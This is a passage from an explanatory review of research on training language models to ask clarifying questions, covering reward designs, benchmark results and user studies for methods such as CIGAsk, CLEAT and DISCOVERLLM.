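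This reward can't teach a model to ask if it never does, because there is no reply to score. A second reward therefore uses the datasets' labels for ambiguous questions. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. On a clear question, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets no bonus for answering directly. The model earns a separate score if its final answer matches the correct one.

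The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, trained separately for each benchmark. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer on the first two benchmarks and exact matches on the third.

| Benchmark | Ambiguous questions | Prompt only | Example conversations only | CIGAsk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACIFIC (financial tables) | 16% | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| AbgCoQA (text passages) | 22% | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
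| AmbigNQ (general knowledge) | 79% | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

On PACIFIC, the trained model asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. In 100 typical questions, it would ask for clarification on 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so most of its requests would be unnecessary. With the same training, Gemma 2 9B made fewer unnecessary requests, asking for clarification on 81.3% of the ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of the clear ones.

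With only the first reward, the Qwen model asked about just 17.1% of the ambiguous questions. With only the second, it asked about 76.3%, but its answers after asking were less accurate than with both rewards (0.70 instead of 0.77). Training on the final answers alone, with neither reward, raised the overall score from 0.58 to 0.68, nearly half of the total gain. Each figure comes from a single training run, and changing the size of the second reward to 0.1 or 0.5 lowered the score to about 0.70, so the main result may overstate the benefit.

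### Why an ask rate needs a second figure

A question can be informative without being useful, such as one about the choice of wrapping paper. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains an agent to ask the questions that most improve the result.

The training method CLEAT measures the value of a question by continuing the same task in two ways. In some runs, the agent first gets the answer to the question, and in others it carries on as it normally would. The question's value is the difference in average success between the two sets of runs. CLEAT repeats these comparisons during training because, as the agent improves, it may make more use of the answer or no longer need it.

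On IN3, a benchmark that mixes underspecified and complete instructions, a Qwen3-4B agent trained this way asked a question on 85.6% of the underspecified ones. Its judgment accuracy was 83.95%, up from 65.74% without training. This measure covers all the instructions and also counts going ahead as correct when nothing is missing.

The two figures must be read together because an agent that always asks has a perfect ask rate. Judgment accuracy penalises unnecessary questions, but it also depends on the mix of instructions. If *s* is the share that is underspecified and *c* is the share of complete instructions on which the agent goes ahead, then

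0.8395 = 0.856*s* + *c*(1 − *s*)

If half the instructions were underspecified, CLEAT would have gone ahead on 82% of the complete ones, and an agent that always asked would score 50%. If 90% were underspecified, CLEAT would have gone ahead on 69% of the complete ones, and always asking would score 90%, which is higher than CLEAT's score. Reporting *c* directly would avoid the problem.

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* does report the two kinds of request separately. Its benchmark takes complete requests to a commercial assistant and removes either the task alone or the task and most of the details. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points can become "Help me work on this article". For training, a stronger model that can see the missing information proposes several questions at each point in a conversation, and a simulated user answers them. Each question's score combines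 what it uncovers immediately with how well the rest of the conversation can go.

After training on these scores, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions in response to 88.4% and 91.2% of the requests in the two vague sets, but only 5.2% of the complete ones. Training it to imitate the highest-scoring conversations achieved most of the effect, with rates of 82.0%, 85.6% and 6.4%.

Imitation doesn't always work so well. Imitating CIGAsk's example conversations produced no questions. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that imitating invented conversations lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on professional writing tasks from 0.50 to 0.46, while rewarding questions that uncovered hidden information raised it to 0.65. The quality of the examples may explain why imitation worked better in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, which selected its examples from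 many alternatives.

### Users who lose patience

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained Qwen3-8B to ask about details missing from image requests. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as a natural request. Qwen3-8B could ask one question per hidden detail before writing a description for an image generator. A simulated user with the full description answered only what Qwen3-8B asked, and the reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the final description.

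One version trained with a patient user who answered every question. Another trained with an impatient user who could stop at any point and was more likely to do so as the conversation went on. When tested with an impatient user, the second version recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, slightly less than the first version's 69.1%, although the researchers had expected it to learn to ask its most valuable questions first. When tested with a patient user, the first version recovered 78.2%, compared with 27.7% before training.

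They then compared this version with the untrained model in a preregistered study of 76 people. Participants saw a photograph, wrote a request to recreate it, and answered as many of the model's questions as they liked, up to 15. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.8 questions and finished in about 440 seconds, compared with 4.9 questions and 534 seconds with the untrained one. The trained model's images also became more similar to the photographs, gaining 0.016 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0085 for the untrained model's.

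The trained model asked fewer questions, but they were about 21 words longer, and the average conversation grew from 195 words to 267. Across four comparisons of text and images, the trained model's advantage in quality was smaller with people (0.014 to 0.034) than with simulated users (0.040 to 0.195). One possible reason is that people left less out of their opening requests, which had a median length of 74 words.

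In the study with people, both models kept asking questions until the participant stopped them, so the study tested how well they chose questions but not how well they judged when to ask. In simulations where the trained models could decide when to ask, they asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less of the hidden information.

### Underestimating how much is missing

Models without special training also tend to stop asking questions too soon. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* measures this with 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In one example, a hidden animal that can swim might be a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle. Asking whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers is enough to identify it. If it has gills, it must be the shark, and the other two questions are unnecessary.

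In logic problems that lacked two facts, models underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it. Telling them the true number barely improved their choice of what to ask for. They could solve the same problems when given all the facts, so they struggled with gathering the information.

A wrong first question did little harm if the model kept looking for relevant facts. The order of questions mattered more in medical problems, where one finding determines which test is relevant next. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they eventually learned everything they needed.

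Training only partly improves how models resolve gaps. On AskMind, a set of questions with missing information, CLEAT resolved every missing point in 34.9% of tasks but gave the right final answer in 48.4%. So in at least 13.5% of tasks, it reached the right answer without resolving every missing point, whether by inference, by default or by luck.

### Users who don't know what they want yet

The people recreating photographs could look at the target image throughout. Other users, like the first-time visitor to China, may need to see a draft before they can answer a question. In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train models to help such users work out what they want.

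Their simulated user has a tree of wishes that runs from general to specific, such as from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" to "includes a cat". At first, the user knows only the general wishes. If the model asks about a pet or writes a draft with one, the user discovers that wish and can then discover the wish for a cat. Several near misses can also reveal a wish. The model earns one point for each wish the user discovers and loses up to one point for an overlong reply.

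Qwen3-8B's discovery score in creative writing was 39.0 with a suitable prompt and 45.2 after training. The untrained, unprompted model mostly kept revising a single draft, while the trained one alternated between offering options and developing one of them. Training did not improve Llama 3.1 8B's score in technical writing, where the best trained version scored 49.0 and the untrained model 49.1.

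Kim and colleagues then asked 75 people to write a story, poem or personal essay using one of three models. Of those using the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the untrained model with a prompt. With about 25 people per group, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. People using the trained model tended to finish sooner. Some said it anticipated what they wanted, but others found its options overwhelming, and one complained that it removed an idea they had asked it to adjust.

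Even this simulated user has a fixed answer, because the researchers built each tree from a finished piece of work. The user can discover a wish already in the tree, but the model can't talk them into a new one. A real person with no firm preference might adopt whatever the model offers first, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't represent wishes formed this way. They also assume that users don't change their minds. This seems reasonable for short writing tasks, since only 4 of the 75 conversations contained a genuine reversal.

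### Better inference or just more questions?

The clearest evidence on whether training improves inference comes from M R and colleagues, who also tested their models without letting them ask questions. The untrained model's description included 14.8% of the hidden details and the patient-trained model's included 13.6%, so that training had improved the model's questions but not its guesses. The impatient-trained model did slightly better, at 18.2%.

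In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, the model's answers improved even on complete requests, where it rarely asked anything. A score for how well the final answer covered the full request rose from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete requests, from 0.49 to 0.64 on the first vague set, and from 0.38 to 0.67 on the vaguer one. Part of the gain on vague requests may therefore come from better use of what users had already said.

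Two examples from CLEAT suggest that an agent can learn more than when to ask questions. Given a request for a script that averages data from a file, the untrained agent always used the first column, while the trained one wrote a script that let the user choose a column by name. A measure based on questions would count this as a failure because the trained agent didn't ask any. In a travel task, a user wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained agent copied the phrase into a search that didn't work, while the trained agent chose flights with a single airline. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

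CIGAsk's rewards may even discourage inference. A perfect answer earns 1 point. On a question labelled "ambiguous", a model that works out the intended reading and answers without asking gets 0.7, while a model that asks first gets about 1.3 plus any reward for a useful reply. The rewards therefore do little to teach the model to look for clues in the context, unless the question's labellers had already taken them into account.

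These experiments show that training can make models ask when they would otherwise have guessed. None of them kept a vague request fixed while changing the evidence about the user, so it is still untested whether a trained model would skip the passport question when its notes already include the traveller's nationality.

### New tasks and real users

Training models to ask for clarification partly carries over to unfamiliar tasks. After the training in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Qwen3.5-27B asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, a separate set of factual questions, and Gemma 3 27B did so on 34.4%, up from 1.1% for both. These rates are still far below the roughly 90% on the benchmark's own vague requests.

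CIGAsk's low ask rates on new datasets are harder to interpret. After training on financial tables, the model asked for clarification on 9.4% of the general questions in NQ Open, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of restraint. But AmbigNQ draws its questions from the same original collection and labels most of them ambiguous, so the model may have missed gaps.

The gains for agents have been small. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to monitor an agent's tool calls and question the user when something was missing. They rewarded this clarification model when the exchange made the user's true goal more probable. The simulated user revealed details only in response to specific questions, so that vague questions would not be rewarded. Across five agents, the clarification model raised success by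 3.7% and added 0.3 steps per task.

In one of their tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained only on online shopping raised success on airline tasks from 14.3% to 17.3%, a difference of one or two tasks out of 50. An untrained version asked more than three times as many questions across both kinds of task and slightly lowered success on the airline tasks.

Most of this training also relies on simulated users who answer accurately. When Li and colleagues replaced the GPT-4o simulator with a weaker one that gave a suitable reply in only one of eight checked cases, CIGAsk's score on financial questions fell from 0.80 to 0.68, and the model asked for clarification on 46% of the ambiguous questions instead of 87%. Real users are probably more reliable than that simulator, but they also misread questions, lose interest and change their minds. A model trained only with accurate answers may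 overestimate how much asking a question will help.

The two studies in which people used the trained models involved writing and image generation, where a wrong guess usually means another draft. Neither tested an agent that could delete a file or spend money, so they don't show whether such training would make an agent ask before doing something the user can't undo.
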